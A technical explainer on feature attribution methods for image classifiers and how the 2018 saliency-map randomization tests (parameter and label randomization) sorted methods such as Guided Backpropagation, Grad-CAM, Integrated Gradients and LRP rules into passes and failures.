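# How the choice of attribution methods changed after the saliency randomization tests

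## The attribution methods and the two randomization tests

An attribution method scores each input feature of a model by how much it contributes to the model's output. For an image classifier, the features are pixels, and overlaying the scores on the image gives a saliency map, which is bright where the scores are high and dark where they are near zero. People use these maps to check whether the label "dog" depends on the dog or on the lawn behind it, to find out why a network fails, or to give a doctor some reason to trust a prediction.

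The classifier takes an image $x$, which is a list of $d$ pixel values, and computes a score $S_c(x)$ for every class $c$. The class with the highest score is its answer. An attribution method takes the network, the image and one class, and returns $d$ numbers. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) points out that nobody has a set of correct numbers to compare these with. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that there are $d$ unknown numbers and only one output to divide among them, so infinitely many divisions fit. Researchers proposed many attribution methods, and for years they judged them mostly by eye.

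In October 2018, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced a check that was easy to run in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers and looked at whether the saliency map changed. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method known for its sharp pictures, hardly changed. It is harder to establish whether people then stopped using the methods that failed, and whether they stopped because of the tests, than to establish the failure itself. Some of the most important differences between the methods come down to a single step, so it helps to know first how they work.

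### Methods that use the true derivative

The simplest method is the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear classifier, $S_c(x) = w_c^T x + b_c$, where the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but near any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score:

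$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}$$

Backpropagation computes all the derivatives in one pass, working back layer by layer from the output. For color images, Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute derivative among each pixel's three color channels.

The gradient measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed by a tiny amount. This can be misleading where the score has flattened out, a problem usually called saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU (the rectified linear unit) returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. Its gradient at $x=2$ is therefore zero, even though increasing $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to its maximum of 1.

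Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of its pixel:

$$E_{\text{g}\times\text{i}}(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. Adebayo and colleagues mention relief from saturation among its merits, but in the example above the product is $2 \times 0$, so the relief is partial at best. The product also brings the image itself into the map. A pixel with value 0 can never light up, and an edge in the photograph can show up as an edge in the map even if the derivatives contain none.

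Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in March 2017, deals with saturation directly. It needs a baseline image $x'$, usually black, and averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual image:

$$E_{\text{IG},i}(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The integral uses the derivative at each point on the line. In the one-variable example with baseline 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which equals $f(2) - f(0)$. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the output at the image and the output at the baseline, which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient computations.

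A different complaint about gradient maps is that they look like static. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, traced one pixel's derivatives while adding so little noise to an image that no human could see the change, and the derivatives swung widely. Their remedy, from June 2017, is to average over noisy copies:

$$E_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} E(x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

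Here $E$ is the gradient by default, though any other attribution method can take its place. "SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports that noise of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values worked well, and that using more than about 50 noisy copies changed little. It leaves open whether the static in the original maps was meaningless, since the network could really be relying on scattered pixels.

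Grad-CAM stops the backward pass long before the pixels. The last convolutional layer of an image network holds a stack of feature maps $A^k$, small grids that record where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the derivatives of the class score over each grid of $Z$ cells to get one weight per feature map, then add up the maps with those weights:

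$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The final ReLU keeps only the regions that raise the class's score. The resulting map is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells on two of the standard networks of the time. Software then enlarges it to the size of the image.

### Changing the rule at the ReLU

Deconvnet, Guided Backpropagation and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) are modified backpropagation methods. They replace the true derivative with another rule during the backward pass.

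Deconvnet was originally a way to see what pattern in an image excites a particular feature map in the middle of a network, rather than an attribution method. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) kept one activation, set the others in its layer to zero, and ran the network in reverse. At each layer, down to the pixels, they put values back at the positions where pooling had found its maxima (recorded earlier as "switches"), passed the result through a ReLU, and applied the layer's filters in transposed form.

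A month later Simonyan and colleagues compared the procedure with ordinary backpropagation, step by step. The filtering and the unpooling turned out to be identical. The only difference is at the ReLU. Write $z$ for the number that enters a ReLU on the forward pass (its pre-activation) and $g$ for the signal that arrives from the layer above on the way back. What goes on down to the layer below is then

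$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Gradient:}\quad & g\cdot\mathbf{1}[z>0]\\
\text{Deconvnet:}\quad & g\cdot\mathbf{1}[g>0]\\
\text{Guided Backpropagation:}\quad & g\cdot\mathbf{1}[z>0]\cdot\mathbf{1}[g>0]
\end{aligned}
$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced Guided Backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014). They had trained a network without pooling layers, and Deconvnet produced no recognizable structure from its higher layers because there were no switches to record. Guided Backpropagation applies the conditions from both ordinary backpropagation and Deconvnet when passing a signal back through a ReLU, which produced much cleaner images. According to a figure caption in the paper, neither Deconvnet nor Guided Backpropagation computes a true gradient.

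Take a layer of four ReLUs with pre-activations $(2, -1, 3, -2)$ and incoming gradients $(0.5, 0.7, -0.4, -0.3)$:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation $z$ | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Incoming signal $g$ | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Gradient | 0.5 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Deconvnet | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit 2 was off for this image, so a small change in its input would not have affected the class score. The gradient is therefore zero, while Deconvnet passes down the largest value in the row. (Deconvnet's rule does not depend on $z$, although Sundararajan and colleagues describe it as passing signal only through ReLUs that are on. Their description is correct for Guided Backpropagation.) Unit 3 was on, and raising it would have lowered the class score. Both modified rules discard this information about the network's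 decision, and Wang and colleagues list the failure to show negative influence as a clear drawback of the two methods.

Guided Grad-CAM combines two of the methods above. Selvaraju and colleagues had noticed that Guided Backpropagation drew nearly the same picture for "cat" as for "dog" on a photograph containing both animals. Grad-CAM told the animals apart but could not show whiskers or stripes. So they stretched the Grad-CAM map to full size and multiplied the two:

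$$E_{\text{GGC}} = \text{upsample}(L^c) \odot E_{\text{GBP}}$$

Within the region that Grad-CAM selects, all the fine detail is Guided Backpropagation's, along with whatever is wrong with it.

### Layer-wise Relevance Propagation

Bach and colleagues published LRP in July 2015. It begins with the class score, calls that amount the relevance of the output neuron, and shares it out among the neurons of the layer below, then the next layer, and so on down to the pixels. Most of the rules aim to keep the total constant along the way. An LRP rule is the formula for the sharing. Let $a_i$ be the activation of neuron $i$, $w_{ij}$ its weight into neuron $j$ one layer up, and $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ its contribution. The epsilon rule gives each neuron a share in proportion to its contribution:

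$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j} + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}\big)}\,R_j$$

The small number $\epsilon$ keeps the denominator away from zero.

On a ReLU network, the epsilon rule reduces to gradient times input if $\epsilon$ is zero and the denominator includes the bias terms, as Shrikumar and colleagues showed. The denominator then equals the activation of neuron $j$, which is also a factor in the numerator of the next layer up, so the two cancel. Cancelling through the whole network leaves the input times a product of weights, and that product is the gradient.

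The other LRP rules differ from it in how they treat negative contributions. Superscripts $+$ and $-$ stand for the positive and the negative part of a number. The alpha-beta rule handles the two parts separately, with $\alpha - \beta = 1$ so that the total stays the same:

$$R_i = \sum_j \left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+} - \beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^-}\right) R_j$$

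With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ negative contributions drop out altogether. In layers whose inputs are never negative, which is the normal case after a ReLU, that is the z-plus rule:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}^+}\,R_j$$

The gamma rule, from 2019 and so later than the randomization tests, sits in between. It favors positive weights by an adjustable amount $\gamma$ without discarding the negative ones:

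$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'}\,(w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^+)}\,R_j$$

Suppose a neuron with relevance 2 has two inputs that contribute 3 and −1. The epsilon rule (with $\epsilon = 0$) assigns them relevances of 3 and −1. The alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ assigns 4 and −2, the z-plus rule assigns 2 and 0, and the gamma rule with $\gamma = 1$ assigns 2.4 and −0.4. Each pair adds up to 2. These differences compound over dozens of layers, so saying that a study "used LRP" is not very informative without naming the rule, and conclusions about one rule do not carry over to the others.

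### The two tests

Adebayo and colleagues based their tests on randomization tests in statistics, which compare a real experiment with a scrambled one. The parameter randomization test scrambles the model's weights. For a linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the weights changes the explanation. An edge detector is an image filter that highlights sharp transitions without using a network, so its output for a given image doesn't depend on the weights. The test shows whether a given attribution method behaves more like the gradient or the edge detector.

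The main version of the parameter randomization test is cascading randomization. The experimenter computes a saliency map from the trained network, re-initializes the output layer with random values, and computes the map for the same image again. The experimenter then randomizes the next layer down as well, and continues layer by layer until no trained weights remain, comparing the new map with the original at each step. In the other version, the experimenter randomizes only one layer at a time and keeps the trained values in the rest, which isolates how much the map depends on that layer.

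Adebayo and colleagues applied the cascade to networks as large as Inception v3, a standard classifier for ImageNet photos. They randomized it block by block in 17 stages, including the biases and normalization variables. They also used two small networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing). They drew the random values from a truncated normal distribution and got the same results with a uniform one. Their appendix defines eight methods: gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad, and VarGrad, which takes the variance over noisy copies where SmoothGrad takes the mean. They tested the epsilon rule of LRP only in a small side experiment on MNIST. They did not test Deconvnet or the other LRP rules, so any judgment on those has to come from later work or from theory.

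In the data randomization test, the experimenter instead shuffles the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 may carry the label 7, and trains a fresh network of the same design on them. Large networks can memorize the shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained until accuracy on the shuffled training set passed 95 percent, but these networks did no better than guessing on new images. They then computed maps for the same test images from networks trained on the true and shuffled labels. In their medical example, if a model's explanations stayed the same after it was trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, those explanations would have nothing to do with how scans relate to diagnoses.

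Both tests need a measure of how similar two maps are. Spearman rank correlation compares the order of the pixels' scores and ignores their size. It is 1 when both maps rank the pixels in the same order, 0 when the two orders are unrelated, and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. Adebayo and colleagues computed it once on the signed scores and once on their absolute values, which can give very different results. For example, the maps $(4, -3, 2, -1)$ and $(-4, 3, -2, 1)$ have a rank correlation of −1 with signs and 1 without.

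SSIM, the structural similarity index, is meant to be closer to what a viewer sees. It slides a small window, here 5 pixels wide, over both images, compares average brightness, contrast and pattern within each window, and averages the results over all positions. Identical images score 1 and unrelated noise scores about 0. Another measure correlates the directions of local edges in the two maps. Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM and the edge measure only on the ImageNet maps, since they considered both suited to natural photographs. To calibrate the measures, they compared gradient maps of 50 images with random noise, and every measure was within 0.002 of zero, so high values indicate some real similarity between maps.

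The tests can rule out an attribution method but cannot show that it is good. A map that stays the same after the network's parameters are randomized cannot be a good guide to what the network learned, but a program that output new random noise for every network would pass easily. Gevaert and colleagues therefore treat the parameter randomization test as a pass/fail check and leave it out of their benchmark, which requires a numerical score for quality.

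### Adoption, and what would count as an effect of the tests

"People use this method" can mean at least four different things, and they need separate counts.

An attribution method can be recommended in a survey, textbook or guideline, cited in a paper, offered in software, or used by researchers to explain a model in a study. Only the last of these is practice, and the others may influence practice after a delay, or not at all. Citations are easy to count but hard to interpret, because authors also cite work they criticize. The paper by Springenberg and colleagues that is cited for Guided Backpropagation is mostly about whether networks need pooling layers, so a citation of it may have nothing to do with saliency maps. In software, a method has a stronger position if it is the default than if it is merely available. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, a documentation page for Facebook's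 open-source attribution library, still had an entry for Guided Backpropagation and Deconvnet in 2026. This shows that users can run these methods, but not whether anyone does.

Suppose one of these four did shift. Three signs would point to the randomization tests as the cause.

1. The shift follows October 2018. A decline of Guided Backpropagation that was already under way in 2017 needs another explanation. Some lag is to be expected as well, since a paper that came out in early 2019 probably rests on methods chosen the year before.

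2. The shift separates methods that failed from methods that passed. If all the gradient-based methods lose ground together, a change of fashion or of network design is a better guess than a test that sorted them into two groups.

3. Authors give the tests as their reason. This is the most direct evidence, and most likely the scarcest, because applied papers have little cause to discuss a method they decided against.

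Timing is the weakest of these on its own, because other papers had already criticized Guided Backpropagation before the tests appeared. Selvaraju and colleagues wrote in 2016 that it barely distinguishes between classes. Adebayo and colleagues cite a similar criticism in a 2016 paper by Mahendran and Vedaldi, and a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues from earlier in 2018 that covers both Guided Backpropagation and Deconvnet. Any of these could have led someone to drop Guided Backpropagation in 2019. Separation has a similar weakness. Grad-CAM takes little compute and works on many kinds of convolutional network without retraining, so it could have gained on Guided Backpropagation even without the tests. A stated reason is harder to explain away, though an author may also cite a well-known paper to justify a choice made on other grounds.

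## What the randomization experiments found for each method

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues gave clear results for only four of their eight methods. The gradient and Grad-CAM passed, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. They did not say outright whether Integrated Gradients and gradient times input passed. They discussed SmoothGrad in half a sentence and plotted curves for VarGrad without commenting on them.

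Adebayo and colleagues set no numerical threshold for passing. They judged the methods by looking at the maps and similarity curves, and later readers could judge them differently. Before randomization, the networks were accurate enough to be worth explaining. Inception v3 had the correct class among its top five predictions for 93.9 percent of ImageNet test images. On MNIST, the small convolutional network reached 99.2 percent accuracy and the fully connected one 98.7 percent.

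### The gradient and Grad-CAM

In the paper's main example, a photo of a junco, the gradient map lost its resemblance to the original map as Adebayo and colleagues successively randomized the layers of Inception v3 from the top down. Its signed rank correlation with the original fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Training a model on shuffled labels also substantially changed the gradient and SmoothGrad maps.

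A few months earlier, the same group had judged the gradient more harshly. In the workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran the cascade on Inception v3 and two MNIST networks, with 200 test images per dataset. On Inception v3, the rank correlation for the gradient and Integrated Gradients dropped at first, then held up well while they randomized the middle of the network. They concluded that networks with random weights produce explanations similar to those of trained networks. They made no exception for the gradient, although its maps changed more than those of the other methods. They guessed that the maps mostly reflect low-level features, which a convolutional network picks up to some extent even without training.

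By October the gradient had passed. The group used the same network and cascade as before but more measures, including one that kept the signs of the scores. The gradient therefore passed partly by comparison with Guided Backpropagation, which did not change at all.

Grad-CAM's pass also depends on the measure used. Adebayo and colleagues report that its maps changed during the cascade and became more disconnected after training on shuffled labels. But in the caption to their SSIM plot for ImageNet, they note that Grad-CAM is clustered at the top with Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, so it would have failed if judged by SSIM alone. A likely reason is that its maps are so coarse. After enlargement, a window 5 pixels wide contains almost no pattern, so even two quite different maps can look alike window by window.

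A different experiment supports the view that Grad-CAM depends on what the network computes. In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) kept the weights fixed and changed the class. They used VGG-16, an older image classifier with 16 layers of weights. For each of 1,000 ImageNet images, they compared the map for the class the network predicted as most likely with the map for the least likely class. Grad-CAM's two maps were negatively correlated, so regions that counted for one class tended to count against the other. For Guided Backpropagation, the correlation was close to 1 at every layer they tried.

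### Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM

Adebayo and colleagues found no change in the Guided Backpropagation maps for any network or dataset they tested, however many layers the cascade had randomized. Randomizing any single layer on its own also made almost no difference.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" includes a medical example in its appendix, using an Inception v4 network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. It compares Guided Backpropagation maps for one X-ray before and after replacing all the network's weights with random values. The two maps are virtually indistinguishable. A radiologist who found the first map convincing would have found the second equally convincing, even though it came from a network that retained nothing from its training on bone X-rays.

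The data randomization results were less unfavorable to Guided Backpropagation. Its maps of MNIST digits changed visibly when the network had learned shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues still objected that the maps gave positive scores to most of the digit and would look plausible to anyone who didn't know about the labels. This objection is fair, but a plausible map is weaker evidence against the method than an unchanged one, and the main evidence comes from the parameter randomization test.

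Guided Grad-CAM failed in the same way, even though the Grad-CAM map that it multiplies by Guided Backpropagation did change. Presumably the fine detail from Guided Backpropagation dominates both the similarity measures and how the result looks.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an ordinary edge detector. Guided Backpropagation and its variants produced the maps most similar to that output, and their maps also changed least under randomization. When they blacked out everything in an image except its edges and computed the maps again, the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps looked much the same as before.

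Edges in a saliency map don't prove that a method ignores the network, though, because the true gradient can produce them too. Adebayo and colleagues showed this with a network that has one 3-by-3 filter $w$, a ReLU at every position, and a sum over all positions as its output $\ell(x)$. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if the ReLU at position $(i,j)$ is on and 0 if it is off. Away from the border of the image, the gradient is

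$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\;w_{kl}$$

Each pixel's score depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are on. In a uniform patch of sky, the on/off pattern is the same everywhere, so all the pixels get the same score. At an edge the pattern is different, so the edge shows up in the map. This doesn't require trained filters, so a viewer who sees a bird's outline in the map knows that the photo contains one but may have learned nothing about the classifier.

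### Integrated Gradients and the dispute about signs

For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the results depended on the similarity measure. The shape of the junco was still recognizable after Adebayo and colleagues had randomized several blocks of Inception v3, and the rank correlation of absolute values, SSIM and the edge measure all reflected this. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost immediately, and on Inception v3 its curve coincided with the gradient's. The results of data randomization on MNIST were similar, in that many scores changed sign but the digit remained easy to see.

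The cause is the multiplication by the input. Adebayo and colleagues drew two random vectors $u$ and $v$ and compared $x \odot u$ with $x \odot v$ for the same image $x$. The image was visible in both products. A pixel with a large value usually gets a score of large magnitude whatever the random number is, and only the sign varies.

In a linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x$ with random weights, the gradient $w$ is white noise, while Integrated Gradients gives $(x - x') \odot w$, a noisy copy of the image. (The paper's formula has an extra factor of one half. That must be a slip, since completeness requires the scores to add up to $w \cdot (x - x')$, but it does not affect the argument.)

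Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the three inventors of Integrated Gradients, had already objected to the workshop paper in June 2018. They blamed their method's apparent insensitivity on two choices in the analysis, taking absolute values and including pixels whose score is zero by definition. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero, whatever the network, and nearly 80 percent of a typical MNIST image is black.

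The zeros have a surprisingly large effect. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the pixels is zero in both maps, and the remaining scores are positive and completely unrelated. For a large image, the rank correlation is then approximately

$$\rho = \frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2}$$

With half the pixels black, this comes to 0.86, in line with a simulation by Sundararajan and Taly that gave more than 0.8. With 80 percent black, it is 0.98, so two unrelated explanations would look almost identical by this measure because both leave the background blank. Keeping the signs removes the problem, since the zeros then fall in the middle of the ranking, between the positive and negative scores.

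Sundararajan and Taly reran the cascade on 50 MNIST images. The signed correlation fell to 0.0. When they took absolute values and left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped sharply as soon as the output layer was randomized, then leveled off at around 0.4. Multiplying the same images by random vectors gave an average correlation of 0.424, so the shared input alone would produce about as much correlation as remained.

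They also drew the maps differently, with positive and negative scores in separate channels. In the map of an "8", parts of the digit flipped from positive to negative during the cascade, and the trained network highlighted whole strokes where the random ones produced disjointed fragments. The size of the scores changed too. Their sum approached zero as the network lost its ability to recognize the digit, but this isn't visible in a picture if the software stretches every map to the full range of brightness. Adebayo and colleagues conceded in a footnote to the October paper that their own rescaling ignores such properties, but argued that it makes no difference to how people perceive the pictures.

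Sundararajan and Taly examined one method on one dataset, and they said they had not shown that attribution methods are trustworthy. They also agreed that visualization needed more work, because people look at pictures rather than lists of numbers.

By October the two sides hardly disagreed about the facts. Adebayo and colleagues now reported the rank correlation with and without signs. They still argued that an analyst who relies on the picture could mistake a map from a network trained on random labels for a legitimate one. This is a real danger if the software shows absolute values on a single color scale, but much less of one if a program uses the signed scores directly.

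Later papers cited different parts of the 2018 results, depending on the question they were asking. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, treat gradient times input as a failure because the bird remains visible. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, write that the 2018 paper reported only Guided Backpropagation as failing, which excludes Integrated Gradients from the failures and overlooks Guided Grad-CAM. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, list Integrated Gradients among the methods that did better than others in the randomization tests. All of these readings are defensible, except for the omission of Guided Grad-CAM. Integrated Gradients is therefore a poor indicator of the tests' influence, since someone who adopted it after 2018 and someone who dropped it could both cite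 the same paper. Guided Backpropagation is a much better indicator.

### Deconvnet and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation

The 2018 experiments did not cover Deconvnet. The side experiment tested LRP's epsilon rule and DeepLIFT, a method that compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. Adebayo and colleagues reported only curves for these two methods and drew no conclusion about either. On ReLU networks without bias terms, both are equivalent to gradient times input, so one would expect them to share its mixed result.

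Gupta and Arora ran an LRP comparison in 2019 while testing their own remedy, which computes a map for every class and compares the scores at each pixel. The chosen class's map keeps a positive score only if no other class has a higher score at that pixel, and a negative score only if no other class has a lower one. The remedy sets all other scores to zero.

When the cascade was applied to VGG-16, ordinary LRP maps still showed a bird after several blocks were random, and the competitive version removed much of it. On the larger VGG-19, the bird stayed visible in the gradient times input map no matter which layer was randomized, while the competitive map went almost blank immediately. In a network trained on MNIST with shuffled labels to more than 98 percent training accuracy, the digit 3 was visible in the gradient times input map but disappeared under competition.

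This is weak evidence about LRP, because Gupta and Arora judged the maps by eye, without a similarity score, and did not name the LRP rule they used. If it was the basic rule, they were seeing the input itself in the maps, as with gradient times input. If it was a rule that drops negative contributions, the maps might not have depended on the upper layers at all, which is a much more serious fault.

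Passing the test also doesn't show that the competitive version's map of a trained network is right. In a random network every class is equally likely to win a pixel, so Gupta and Arora put the chance that a pixel survives at $1/k$ for $k$ classes. (Counting wins at the negative end as well makes it about $2/k$.) ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the map of a random network has to be nearly blank, which is enough to pass.

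Sixt and colleagues tested the modified backpropagation methods more systematically. They ran the cascade on VGG-16, the more recent ResNet-50, and a small network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photos, using 200 images and SSIM. Deconvnet, Guided Backpropagation, and LRP with the z-plus rule failed. So did Deep Taylor Decomposition, which applies the z-plus rule in most layers, and PatternAttribution, which tries to separate signal from noise in each layer's input before passing relevance back. Of the modified backpropagation methods they tested, only DeepLIFT passed. They do not count LRP's basic rule among these methods because it amounts to gradient times input. They also explain mathematically why the z-plus rule loses information from the upper layers.

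When Sixt and colleagues randomized the last layer, the sign of an entire z-plus map sometimes flipped while its pattern stayed intact. A signed rank correlation would have recorded this as a complete reversal, so they compared the original map with both the new map and its inverse and kept the higher score. Keeping the signs when comparing maps gives a fairer result for Integrated Gradients, but it could make a z-plus map look far more sensitive to randomization than it is.

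The 2020 paper by Adebayo and colleagues presented the parameter randomization test as a way to check whether a saliency map would reveal a software bug that re-initializes some of a model's weights before use. They ran the cascade on VGG-16 with 200 ImageNet images and 17 attribution methods, which did not include Grad-CAM. Guided Backpropagation, Deconvnet, Deep Taylor Decomposition, PatternNet, PatternAttribution and one preset LRP configuration from the iNNvestigate library all produced maps that did not depend on the weights of the higher layers. The gradient, SmoothGrad, VarGrad, Integrated Gradients and LRP's epsilon rule were among the better performers.

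By 2020, the claim about Guided Backpropagation had narrowed. Experiments in 2018 found that its maps did not change however much of the network was randomized, while the 2020 work found only that they ignore the higher layers. That is still damaging, because the last layers determine which class the network predicts.

In the same paper, Adebayo and colleagues tested the methods on three other kinds of bug, and the modified backpropagation methods did not stand out as worse. In one experiment, they trained a network to tell birds from dogs using pictures with every bird in front of sky and every dog in front of bamboo. They then measured how closely each map matched a reference map of the background. Guided Backpropagation scored 0.82 on SSIM, and Deconvnet and the gradient both scored 0.83. However, they built the reference from the method's own map of the background alone, so a method that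 merely traces edges could also score well. In another experiment, they mislabeled 10 percent of the training images, and none of the methods clearly exposed the mislabeled images.

For the last kind of bug, they fed pictures of clothing to networks trained on something else, such as handwritten digits. Many maps looked similar to those from the correct network, although their pixel rankings were usually unrelated. Guided Backpropagation was an exception with the digit network, with a rank correlation of 0.51, compared with 0.001 for the gradient.

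In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers at a company selling a dog-breed classifier. They saw photos, predicted breeds and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. They rejected the model when its top layer was random, but they based this on the wrong breed predictions and rarely mentioned the maps. The study used only the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, so even maps that respond to the model's weights contributed little to the participants' decisions.

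With Integrated Gradients, participants gave a model trained on random labels a low average rating of 1.94, but they did not detect a model that had learned to rely on the background. They rated that model 3.05 on average, compared with 2.8 for the normal model. With the gradient, they rated the background model 2.35 and the normal model 3.9. These ratings give some support to the concern that Integrated Gradients pictures are hard to interpret, regardless of the signed correlations.

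Adebayo and colleagues explain in the appendix that they used the randomization tests to narrow down the methods for this study. A stated reason like this would link a change in practice to the tests, but they invented the tests, so it is little evidence of how other researchers chose their methods.

### The results by method

The table gives results from 2018 to 2020. "Cascade" means the parameter randomization test from the output layer down, and "labels" means the data randomization test.

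| Method | Test | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Cascade, labels | Changed; passed | Adebayo and colleagues, October 2018 |
| SmoothGrad | Labels | Changed substantially | Adebayo and colleagues, October 2018 |
| SmoothGrad, VarGrad | Cascade | Among the better performers | Adebayo and colleagues, 2020 |
| Grad-CAM | Cascade, labels | Changed; passed, despite high SSIM in the cascade | Adebayo and colleagues, October 2018 |
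| Guided Backpropagation | Cascade, single layers | No change, or almost none; failed | Adebayo and colleagues, October 2018 |
| Guided Backpropagation | Labels | Some change, but the digit still looked plausible | Adebayo and colleagues, October 2018 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Cascade, single layers | No change, or almost none; failed | Adebayo and colleagues, October 2018 |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Cascade, labels | Image stayed visible, signs changed; no clear verdict | Adebayo and colleagues, October 2018 |
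| Integrated Gradients | Cascade, MNIST only | Signed correlation 0.0; about 0.4 for absolute values without black pixels | Sundararajan and Taly, June 2018 |
| Deconvnet | Cascade | Ignored the upper layers; failed | Sixt and colleagues, 2020; Adebayo and colleagues, 2020 |
| LRP, rule not named | Cascade, judged by eye | Bird stayed visible | Gupta and Arora, 2019 |
| LRP, z-plus rule | Cascade | Ignored the upper layers; failed | Sixt and colleagues, 2020 |
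| LRP, epsilon rule | Cascade | Among the better performers | Adebayo and colleagues, 2020 |
| DeepLIFT | Cascade | Passed | Sixt and colleagues, 2020 |

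## Why some backpropagation rules ignore the upper layers

Deconvnet, Guided Backpropagation and the z-plus rule of LRP all failed the cascading randomization test, and all three discard negative values somewhere on the backward pass. Three papers published between 2016 and 2020 explain why this makes an attribution map insensitive to the class and the upper layers. Their arguments differ in strength and cover different methods, so a proof about the z-plus rule, for example, doesn't apply to Guided Backpropagation.

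### Deconvnet and the information from the forward pass

In *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi questioned whether Deconvnet's pictures show what excites a feature map, as Zeiler and Fergus had intended. They pointed out that a reversed network has two inputs. One is a vector $e$ that is 1 for the selected neuron and 0 for the others. The other, $r$, contains the pooling switches and, in some methods, the ReLUs' on/off masks from the forward pass. Zeiler and Fergus first searched for images that strongly excited the neuron, so $r$ already came from an image that contained the right pattern, and the pattern's presence in the output doesn't show that selecting the neuron produced it.

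To separate the effects of the two inputs, Mahendran and Vedaldi kept the masks and switches $r$ fixed and changed the starting signal $e$. They ran a photo through AlexNet, an older image classifier, and then ran the network in reverse from the most active neuron, from a random neuron, and from a random positive mixture of all the neurons. The resulting images barely differed, especially when the reverse pass started from the deepest layers. This suggests why cascading randomization leaves such maps unchanged, since new weights in the upper layers don't affect the masks and switches in the layers below.

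Mahendran and Vedaldi judged selectivity by looking at a few images and did not prove a theorem. They reported the same weakness for the gradient, but later measurements contradict this. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) computed maps for two random classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet images. The distance between the two maps was much larger for the gradient than for Deconvnet or Guided Backpropagation.

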